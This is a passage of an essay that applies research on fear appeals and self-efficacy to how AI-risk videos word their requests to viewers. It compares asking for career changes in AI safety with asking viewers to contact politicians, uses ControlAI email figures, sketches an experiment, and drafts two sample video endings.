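The software engineer can write Python and has a year's savings, so he probably thinks he could do the work. If he also believes that safety research reduces the risk, the model predicts that he will start the reading, and that a scarier video would make him more likely to. If he thinks the companies will ignore what researchers find, he may avoid the subject despite his skills.

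Suppose a recent graduate reacts to the video as the engineer does. A communicator who surveyed her just afterwards would count her as a success. She then takes a course, applies for ten fellowships, and gets ten rejections. She is still afraid, probably more so after months of reading about AI, but she is now much less confident that she can get into the field. Under the model, the next warning will push her towards avoidance. She may stop following AI news, decide that the people who turned her down are a clique, or conclude that they were exaggerating all along.

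The nurse has a different problem, because she can't answer yes to both questions for either of the things Floyd asks for. She may think that a career in AI safety would help, but she can't start one. She could leave a comment in a minute, but she doesn't believe that comments prevent extinction. If she is frightened and these are her only options, the model predicts that she will try to stop worrying. Asking her to call her member of Congress might work better, since she knows she can do it, but only if she has some reason to think that members of Congress can affect what AI companies do.

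These predictions depend on viewers being afraid. Someone who enjoys the video as science fiction never reaches the second judgement, so the ending probably neither helps nor harms them. Nobody knows what share of the audience watches it this way.

Witte's model also fits AI less well than it fits smoking, because it is about one person and one recommended action. A smoker who quits protects his own lungs whatever other smokers do, but the nurse can't protect herself from AI by acting alone. Her answer to "would it work?" therefore depends on what she expects thousands of other people to do.

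### What the experiments found

Witte and Allen tested the model in 2000 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also conveyed high efficacy, and produced the most defensive reactions when it conveyed low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín converted some of their results to standard deviations, so that different experiments could be compared. Statements that the action works had an effect of 0.34 on people's intentions and 0.26 on their behaviour, and statements that people can do it had effects of 0.35 and 0.25. An effect of 0.3 puts the average person who got the message above about 62% of those who did not.

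In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) thought that flawed methods explained much of the disagreement in earlier research, so they included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and measured behaviour rather than intentions. Six studies qualified. Among people with high efficacy, more threat increased the recommended behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations. Among those with low efficacy, more threat seemed to reduce it, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Raising efficacy had a large effect (0.71 standard deviations), but only when the threat was high.

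That is close to what Witte's model predicts. Peters and colleagues concluded that communicators should use threats only when a pilot study has shown that their message raises efficacy. Someone making a video about AI could run such a pilot by testing the ending on a few hundred people before release.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. The results supported the "weak" hypothesis, that fear appeals work less well without such a statement, rather than the "strong" hypothesis, that they backfire without one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

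They also compared high and moderate levels of fear, using only experiments that had tested at least three levels, and found no reliable difference across 21 samples. A communicator who has already frightened an audience probably gains little by frightening it more.

### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

Peters and colleagues warn against frightening people who feel helpless, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no case in which doing so caused harm. Both could be right because they measured different things.

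Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes and intentions with behaviour, although people often agree with a message and then do nothing. They also compared messages with and without a statement about efficacy, rather than people who feel capable with people who don't. Someone who reads a warning about tetanus already knows that a clinic will give her an injection, whether or not the leaflet mentions it, so many of the people behind the 0.21 figure probably felt able to act. Viewers of a video about AI are less likely to feel that way. The six studies with a true low-efficacy group may therefore be more relevant to them, though six is a very small number of studies.

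The argument became heated in 2018, when Kok, Peters and three colleagues published a paper against what they called the false belief in fear appeals. Several groups replied, including White and Albarracín (2018) in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*. Public bodies also disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the method, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective. But researchers on both sides accept that fear does little, at best, for people who feel unable to act, unless something else raises their efficacy. So for the nurse, the dispute is about whether a frightening video that makes no usable request achieves almost nothing or does some harm.

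Bigsby and Albarracín came closest to testing this. Their review covered 84 papers, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. It separated messages that said nothing about efficacy from messages that told people the action was difficult or ineffective. Fear appeals that called the action difficult had an average effect of only 0.09, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.23. These appeals are the nearest equivalent to frightening people and then telling them that the jobs are very hard to get. The result suggests that such a message mostly fails rather than backfires, but it is based on only ten comparisons and 575 people. It also isn't independent of the 2015 result, since Albarracín worked on both reviews and the later one reused more than half of the earlier one's sample.

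Their main finding was that fear appeals had a larger effect when they included a statement that the recommended action works (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18), but telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without).

I doubt this finding applies to careers, where it would mean that reassuring the nurse about her abilities is a waste of time. Only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy separately, so the comparison relies mostly on differences between experiments. Health campaigns also usually ask for things that most people already know they can do, such as using a condom or going for a test, which leaves little room for reassurance to help. Getting a job in AI safety is far harder, and doubts about ability are much more reasonable.

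The finding about whether the action works is easier to apply. Floyd's remark that the field has too few people shows that it needs more, but isn't evidence that the people in it achieve anything. Still, a full-time job is at least in proportion to the danger, so a viewer may find it easier to believe that a job would help than that a comment would.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when the recommended action was something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when it was something they must keep doing, such as exercising regularly (0.21). A career change takes months of repeated effort, whereas calling a politician takes ten minutes. The effect was also larger among university students (0.34) than in samples of the general population (0.14). This difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to expect too much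 from a general audience.

### A threat nobody can escape alone

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health. Of their ten categories, messages about cancer had the largest average effect, at 0.55, and the few about the environment or society had the smallest, at 0.06. One explanation is that people can protect their own lives by getting tested for cancer but can't protect themselves from climate change by giving up flying. The danger from AI is much more like climate change in this respect.

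The low figure for the environment fits this explanation but gives it little support. It comes from only 11 comparisons, which may have differed from the cancer ones in other ways. Messages about dental hygiene, which people can manage by themselves, did hardly better, at 0.10, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

Experiments on climate change have also tested requests for political action, which is closer to what a frightened citizen can do about AI. In a 2016 study, Feldman and Hart gave people messages about whether political action on climate change was possible and effective. The messages influenced people's willingness to take part through their emotions, and hope played an important role. If AI works the same way, a viewer who leaves the video with some hope might do more than one who leaves it only afraid. But people can picture taking part in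 climate action because they have seen decades of marches, petitions and treaties, and most of them probably can't yet picture the equivalent for AI.

None of these experiments asked anyone to change career, and the AI in Context team had no good data on how its own request affects viewers. All claims here about the career-change appeal are therefore inferences from much smaller and usually much easier requests.

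### Success stories and rejection

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the idea of self-efficacy, traced people's belief in their own ability to four sources. The strongest is their own record of success and failure. The belief also comes from watching others they consider similar to themselves, and from encouragement. People also take their mood and bodily state as a sign of how well they are coping, so someone who finishes a video tense and miserable may feel less able to do anything about the problem it describes.

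Readers compare themselves with the person in a success story, so the choice of person matters a great deal. Jess Whittlestone's move from philosophy to AI policy could encourage a humanities student. It would probably do less for the nurse, who would learn more from someone who left a hospital ward at 45, with children at home, and now runs operations at a small charity. Stories about brilliant young researchers could even lower her confidence, if she concludes that the work requires brilliance.

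The story of the late-career job seeker, who sent 51 applications over about 16 months before getting a job, might suit her better. It is less inspiring, but it prepares people for rejection, and someone who expects dozens of rejections is less likely to take the third as proof that they should stop. A communicator who shows only quick successes may raise people's confidence for a few weeks but leave them more disappointed later. Bandura similarly thought that persuasion alone undermines people's confidence more easily than it builds it, and that disappointing results quickly undo an unrealistic boost.

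Rejection affects the strongest source of people's sense that they can help, which is their own record. It should hurt newcomers most, because they have no earlier successes in the field to weigh against it. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* says that a young person typically gets excited about AI safety through a university group or a reading list and is told to pursue a career in it, partly because so few people work on the problem. They try to help, but "their applications keep getting rejected". Another commenter says that people see an opportunity, apply, and then get discouraged about the whole thing.

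The last part of that remark is the most worrying. Someone could give up on fellowships and still feel able to donate or write to a politician. But if the discouragement spreads to the whole subject, the appeal has driven away a supporter as well as an applicant. One reason it might spread, according to the essay, is that applying is especially nerve-racking for people who already feel like impostors, because it makes them concentrate on how others will see them instead of on being useful.

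The author's remedy was to look for small jobs that existing projects needed done, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website. This is sensible in Bandura's terms because it replaces a run of failures with a few small successes. It works only for people who can afford to work unpaid, and it is easy to suggest badly. When one commenter proposed linking to the essay in rejection letters, another objected that applicants could read this as a refusal to pay them and an invitation to do the work for free.

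The wording of a rejection may matter nearly as much as the rejection itself. At the acceptance rates in this field, most rejections are weak evidence about ability, but an applicant who gets a two-sentence email can't tell whether she came close. One rejected applicant gathered letters from more than 20 programmes and found that almost all told people to reapply, whether or not that was good advice. Some programmes do much better. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected candidates that they were near the top. Encouragement is much more believable from someone who has read the application than from a video.

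Rejection doesn't discourage everyone. Many people reapply to MATS, and those who complain about rejection on forums are still interested enough to post there. Their accounts show that rejection can discourage people from the whole field, but not how often it does.

### An experiment on the appeal itself

An experiment could test how the request immediately affects people. Researchers would show everyone the same shortened video about the danger, followed by one of four randomly assigned endings. One group would hear no request, the second a request to consider a career in AI safety, the third a request for civic action, such as asking their representative to support a particular law, and the fourth both.

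The endings would have to be equally good in other respects, with the same presenter and similar evidence that the action helps. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that researchers sometimes unintentionally give the treatment group a more persuasive message. If the career ending had a moving personal story and the civic ending had a list of telephone numbers, the result would mostly reflect the effect of the story. The ending with both requests would also need to be about as long as the others, so each request would have to be shorter.

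*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* offers a useful model for an experiment on AI appeals. The study randomly assigned people to articles that differed in threat and efficacy, then measured their intentions. One of its two pilot studies checked whether people reading online remembered the facts in the article. An AI experiment would need a similar check, because a participant who looked at her phone during the last minute would miss the request.

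Afterwards, participants would rate how serious and how likely they think the danger is. For each action, they would say whether they could do it and whether it would help. They would also say whether they think people acting together can reduce the danger, whether they would rather avoid the subject, and whether they think the presenter exaggerated. The researchers could offer everyone the same links to a course and a letter to a politician, and record who used them. A second survey a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

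Comparing the career ending with no request shows whether the appeal raises or lowers people's sense that they can help. Comparing both requests with the civic request alone is more useful to a communicator who already plans to suggest something everyone can do, because it shows whether adding the career request does any harm. Witte's model predicts that the career ending will raise efficacy among people with technical skills and lower it among people without them, and that the second group will do better if they also hear the civic request. If people without technical skills feel just as capable of helping after the career ending as after no request, much of the worry about the appeal is misplaced.

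The experiment would have to be large, because any effect is likely to be small. In the work of Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages with an efficacy statement did better than those without by 0.22 standard deviations. Changing the last minute of a video probably does less, so 0.1 is a reasonable difference to look for. It would move the average person only from the 50th to the 54th percentile, but over millions of viewers that could matter. The number of people needed in each group is:

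2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Rounding up to allow for unusable answers gives about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all.

That is enough to analyze the whole audience, but not to analyze people with and without technical skills separately. An ordinary sample would also contain few technical people, so the researchers would have to recruit equal numbers of each group.

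| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.1 on the whole audience | 1,570 |
| An effect of 0.1 within each half, technical and non-technical | 3,140 |
| A difference of 0.1 between the effects on the two halves | 6,280 |
| A rise in career changes from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The second row is probably the best compromise. With 3,200 people per group, half of them technical, the experiment would need 12,800 participants. If each cost $5, a guess for a short video and survey, the total would be $64,000, or 40% of Messinger's estimate for the first AI in Context video.

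The last row shows why an experiment like this can't measure career changes. If one viewer in 10,000 changes career because of the appeal, 1,600 people would produce an average of 0.16 career changes, and those might take two years to happen. Studies seldom measure even much easier behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that recorded what people did. In that one, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without it. The review also found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. A result about beliefs would therefore show whether the appeal encourages or discourages people, but not how many of them act.

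The experiment would also miss the harm from rejection, which comes months later and only to people who apply. Fellowships could study this by surveying applicants who just got in and applicants who just missed out, since the two groups are much alike. They could ask both groups, before decisions and again six months later, whether they think they can help in any way. One programme isn't big enough for this, though. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put 63 people on its waiting list. Even if everyone answered and nobody moved off the list, comparing the two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Several fellowships would have to ask the same questions and combine their answers.

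## Choosing and wording the request for a mixed audience

After two videos with more than 11 million views between them, Chana Messinger wrote that her team at 80,000 Hours wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, "but we aren't sure what". A reader from the animal welfare movement asked her how the team would measure success and suggested basing the request on the team's goal, and Messinger agreed. The reader said the team could ask viewers to write down their worries in the comments if it wants public discussion. To get people to talk to their representatives, the video would have to ask for that explicitly and prepare them for it.

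The AI 2027 video doesn't prepare viewers for a request to call Congress, because they spend half an hour watching a committee inside one company decide everything. A request to join the people doing the research fits the story better, which may be one reason the ending favours careers.

### Four possible requests

One option is to ask only for career changes. This request suits an engineer, and suits a hospital operations director even better, since employers in the field are short of people like her and she may not know they exist. It's also short and easy to remember. But it gives a nurse nothing to do, and its failures are hard to see, because a graduate who gives up after ten rejections doesn't tell the communicator. The request makes most sense for an audience that has already been selected, as at a talk for machine-learning students or on a podcast for civil servants.

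Asking only for something small, such as an email to a politician, has the opposite problem. Many people already contact politicians. In a survey by Ohio State University (2025), 21.7% of Americans said they had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year, and other estimates range from 8% to 15%. Even the lowest figure is one person in 12 or 13, far more than could ever move into AI safety. But the engineer may send his email, feel that he has done his part, and never find out that he could have done the work himself. Asking for an email also fails if the politician has no decision to make or the viewer lives in another country.

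A third possibility is to make both requests and say who each one is for. This leaves nobody out, but everyone has to sit through instructions meant for other people, and some will put themselves in the wrong group. "If you're talented" invites confident people and puts off modest ones. "If you work in operations" may miss a ward manager who has run rotas and budgets for years without calling it operations. The nurse could also conclude that the real work is for other viewers and that her request is just there to give her something to do.

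Finally, a communicator can send everyone to an introductory course and use it to sort them, as the founder of Lens Academy recommended to a group of video makers in 2026. The founder divides viewers by whether their skills and circumstances would let them work in the field full time. A technical background helps but isn't essential. Viewers who couldn't work in the field full time can volunteer, donate, make their own videos, talk to friends or take part in politics.

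The founder prefers the course for both groups, arguing that people who have spent 25 hours on the subject are more likely to keep signing letters and giving money than people who have just watched a video. The video maker only has to interest someone enough to open a web page, and the school then teaches them. The founder also tells video makers to count how many people click on the link each month, because views show only that people like a video. But they shouldn't pursue clicks for their own sake, since an easy request will get more of them than a useful one.

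This advice is reasonable, though it comes from someone with an interest in it. Lens Academy runs such a course, but its founder is happy for people to use BlueDot Impact or 80,000 Hours instead. The main difficulty is that many people drop out. Suppose 1% of viewers open the page and 5% of those finish the course. A million views would then produce 500 graduates, and the other 999,500 views would produce nothing unless the page also offered something quicker. The nurse would need 50 evenings to finish the course, studying for half an hour after each shift. If graduates do turn out to be more active, that could be because only people who already cared a great deal were willing to finish.

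The founder also suggests that a school could reach viewers who fear for their jobs but don't yet worry about extinction. It would offer them a free half-hour course on which jobs AI will take first, and use it to introduce the risk of extinction. Some would be glad to learn about both, but others would feel tricked, particularly if they already suspected that the video was a recruitment advert. The school could avoid most of this by saying at the start that the course will also cover extinction.

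### What happened when a video asked for emails

The best evidence on small requests comes from ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence and built an online tool for writing to politicians. On 30 May 2025, a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which asked viewers to use the tool. According to Michaël Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

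Trazzi compares the Siliconversations video with one that ControlAI made with Rational Animations, a much larger channel. The Rational Animations video had 1.4 million views, but after talking to people at both organisations, he believes it led to many fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, the rate was under 0.14% of views, at least 17 times lower than for the Siliconversations video. He thinks Siliconversations did better because the presenter was "relentless" about the emails and made them the whole point of the video.

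That is probably part of the explanation, but a small channel's viewers also tend to be people who like the presenter and the subject, while a video with over a million views has reached many who are only mildly curious. Viewers' trust in the presenter may matter too. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that working with video makers had widened its reach, and all the videos on its own channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined. We can't separate these causes by comparing only two videos.

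The 2.5% is also based on emails rather than people, and one person can send several. An American has two senators and a representative, so a single visit to the tool could produce three messages. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, or about five each. If the Siliconversations viewers were typical, around 375 of them wrote the 2,000 emails, or one person for every 213 views (0.5%), which is still an excellent response to a request in a free video.

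Trazzi proposes judging videos partly by how many viewers take the requested action. He adds that this might be short-sighted, because another kind of video could be the first step in a career change that takes years. His own experience supports this, since he understood more each time as he heard an interview about AI 2027, read the forecast, and watched two videos about it. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* also ranks repeated exposure above link clicks. If this is right, the Rational Animations video may have done more good than its emails suggest, but nobody can tell how much.

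### How many emails a career change is worth

It would be easy to conclude that a request with a 2.5% response must be better than one that almost nobody acts on. But an email takes 17 seconds and a career can last decades. To compare them, a communicator has to multiply each rate by the value of the action. The career request does more good if:

value of one career change ÷ value of one email > emails per view ÷ career changes per view

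For the AI 2027 video, the earlier estimates were one career change per 38,000 views if viewers filled a year's new jobs, and one per 740,000 views if the video brought in 12 people. The table shows how many emails one career change would have to be worth for asking for emails and asking for career changes to do equal good.

| Career changes | If 2.5% of views lead to an email | If 0.14% do |
|---|---|---|
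| 1 per 38,000 views | 950 emails | about 50 |
| 1 per 740,000 views | 18,500 emails | about 1,000 |

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that people on ControlAI's British mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, and that these alone had led an estimated five to ten politicians to sign. That is roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

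Paid staff got most of the other signatures. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, and about half of those who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters became supporters. About three people worked on this for 16 months, a total of four working years. If they got the remaining 115 to 120 signatures, each of them got about 29 or 30 a year, which would have taken between 29,000 and 60,000 emails.

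Both figures are higher than any in the table. On these assumptions, the career request is the best choice even if it brings in only 12 people from almost nine million views, as long as each of them does as well as ControlAI's staff and nobody else would have done the job.

The second condition is the doubtful one. Suppose ControlAI would otherwise have hired someone nine-tenths as good. The recruit then adds only a tenth of those signatures, equivalent to between 2,900 and 6,000 emails a year. That would still far exceed the lower rate of emailing, but she would have to stay three to six and a half years to make up for 18,500 emails. The answer therefore depends on what we assume about who else applied, and a public appeal that attracts hundreds of applicants makes a good substitute more likely.

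The figures for signatures are also uncertain. lgonza discloses belonging to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. The calculation gives three advisers all the credit, although ControlAI had between nine and 15 employees. Most people who enter AI safety do research, which can't be converted into an equivalent number of emails. Signatures on a statement also don't guarantee a law, let alone a safer world.

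A video can ask viewers both to send an email and to consider a career in AI safety. If 0.14% of the AI 2027 video's views had led to an email, it would have produced about 12,500. If a mention of careers had deterred a tenth of those people from writing, ControlAI would have lost about 1,250 emails, worth roughly one signature. One good recruit would more than make up for that. But the career request could do much more damage than this by turning a video with a single purpose into one with a list of suggestions.

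### What Todd suggests for people who keep their jobs

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd suggests that people who want to help from their current jobs could donate, spread the ideas, or help build political will.

Todd argues that people who think AI is the most pressing problem should usually give it their money as well as their time. Extra money and extra workers may be worth different amounts in different fields, but he thinks the gap would have to be extreme to justify working on one cause and giving to another. A nurse who can't test an AI system can use the pay from an extra shift to help fund someone who can, without having to be hired in the field herself. But Todd mentions METR only as an example and says it is far from the best opportunity he knows, so a listener who wants to give $50 still doesn't know where to send it. A talk that ends by asking for money should name somewhere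 to give, preferably not the presenter's own organisation.

Todd thinks spreading the ideas may be even more neglected. He says that everyone seems to be talking about AI but very few people have really taken in what is happening, and that even correcting common mistakes on X is useful. Floyd similarly suggests that viewers talk to friends and family. The nurse might be good at this, since her colleagues know her and have no reason to think she is recruiting. But she has watched only one video and may pass on its guesses as facts. She would do better with one or two claims she can explain and defend than with a general instruction to raise awareness.

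He argues for political action because AI may begin to speed up its own development, and a pause of even a year or two at that point would help a great deal. The companies probably won't all stop by themselves, so governments would need public support to make them. He says anyone can help with this, but "build political will" is too vague to act on, so somebody has to turn it into a specific task.

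Campaigners have started helping people contact their legislators about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* helps Americans find and write to their federal and state representatives. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* provides a phone script, based on material from ControlAI, for supporting a bipartisan bill. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their models, report serious incidents, and submit systems for testing before release. This is easier to ask for than a pause, but it is less than Todd wants. A presenter who thinks only a pause would be enough should explain how the bill brings one closer, or viewers may doubt that the call is worth making.

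### Which request should come first

One well-known finding seems to favour putting the career request first. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week, for at least two years, as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. All of them refused. When they were then asked to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, half agreed. Among students who were asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. By the same logic, a presenter could first ask people to change careers, expect them to refuse, and then ask for their email addresses.

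A video differs from Cialdini's experiments in ways that weaken the comparison. Cialdini thought that making a large request before a smaller one worked because the experimenter appeared to make a concession, and the student felt obliged to make one in return. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Viewers of a video never refuse the larger request to the presenter, who recorded the smaller one in advance and so hasn't conceded anything to them.

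In a third group in Cialdini's experiment, the experimenter described both the two-year commitment and the zoo trip, then asked students to do either one. A video that ends by mentioning careers and then smaller actions makes a very similar request. Only 25% of this group agreed to the trip, compared with 17% of those asked only about the trip. With 24 students in each group, that difference is two people, which could easily be chance. Thomas Feeley and colleagues reviewed 35 years of similar experiments in 2012 and found that people who had first refused a large request were somewhat more likely to agree to a smaller one, but not reliably more likely to go through with it.

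Another classic experiment supports the opposite approach, starting with a small request. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had Californian householders asked to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. About 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects, and this method also depends on people doing something first. That can't happen within the last minute of a video, but it can on a website. Once the engineer has sent his email, the next page could tell him about the course. The first AI in Context video also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, whom it can ask for something more demanding later.

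None of this research covers how a large request affects someone who could never carry it out. The students could have become counsellors, even if they had little wish to. The nurse may take a career request as a sign that the rest of the ending isn't for her, and stop listening before she hears about the email. This is a guess, but it's a better basis for ordering the requests than an analogy with the zoo.

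Most viewers leave before the end of a video, so a request placed there reaches the fewest people. Lens Academy's founder suggests that video makers could put the request near the start instead. The founder thinks this would probably reduce views but increase the share of viewers who act, and doesn't know which effect is larger. For most general audiences, the safest choice is to ask for an action that most people can take, then make the career request immediately afterward.

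### Two endings

Here is an invented ending that mentions only careers:

> The people trying to prevent this are some of the most talented I've met, but there are far too few of them. If you think you could join them, now is the time. You can find out how to use your career to help make AI safe at the link below.

And here is one that says who can act, and how:

> If you live in the United States, you can ask your representative today to support a law that would make AI companies keep a way to shut their systems down. The first link below has the phone number and a script, and the call takes a few minutes. One call won't decide anything, but people in Britain have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails about AI, and campaigners think this persuaded five to ten politicians to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. If you live somewhere else, the second link will help you write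 to your own politicians. Some of you could also work on this full time. Employers say they struggle to find people who have managed researchers, run operations at a growing organisation, or worked in government. If you have done any of these, the third link is for you, even if you have never written code. If you're a student or an engineer, we suggest starting with the free course and not quitting anything yet, because moving into this work often takes a year or more and most applications fail. If yours does, you can still help by contacting your politicians.

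The longer version runs to about 200 words, four times the length of the other, and takes well over a minute to say. That is a drawback, given how well Siliconversations did with a single request. A presenter with only 20 seconds should keep the first two or three sentences and put the rest on a web page.

The request starts with a phone call because almost any adult in the country can make one, and it gives a nurse watching the video something to do before she decides that the video is for other people. It describes what the proposed law would do instead of naming the bill, because people may watch the video for years, while a bill can pass or fail in months. The bill's name belongs on the linked page, where someone can change it.

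The sentence about Britain is included because fear appeals work better when they give people a reason to think the action works. In it, the presenter admits that one call does almost nothing, which viewers already know, and then gives a result they can judge for themselves. That result is modest, is the campaigners' own estimate, and concerns emails to Britain's parliament, so the sentence says "campaigners think". A presenter who finds better American evidence should use it instead.

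In the short version, viewers have to judge whether they are "talented", and many good candidates will rate themselves too low. The longer version lists experience that employers have trouble finding, so that a hospital operations director, for example, can see that the request applies to her. It mentions coding only to say that these people don't need to know how to do it. It doesn't say that anyone can get a job, because that isn't true and beginners who believed it would soon find out.

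The short version tells students and engineers that "now is the time", which someone frightened by the previous half-hour might take as a reason to leave a degree or a salary. The longer version tells them "don't quit anything yet". The free course lets them find out whether they like the subject before they risk either. The warnings about time and rejection will put some people off, including a few who might have succeeded, but they prepare the rest for what usually happens.

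The last sentence is for the graduate with ten rejections. The short version gave her only one way to help, which she has already tried. With the longer version, she would know before applying that she would probably fail and that she could still help afterwards.
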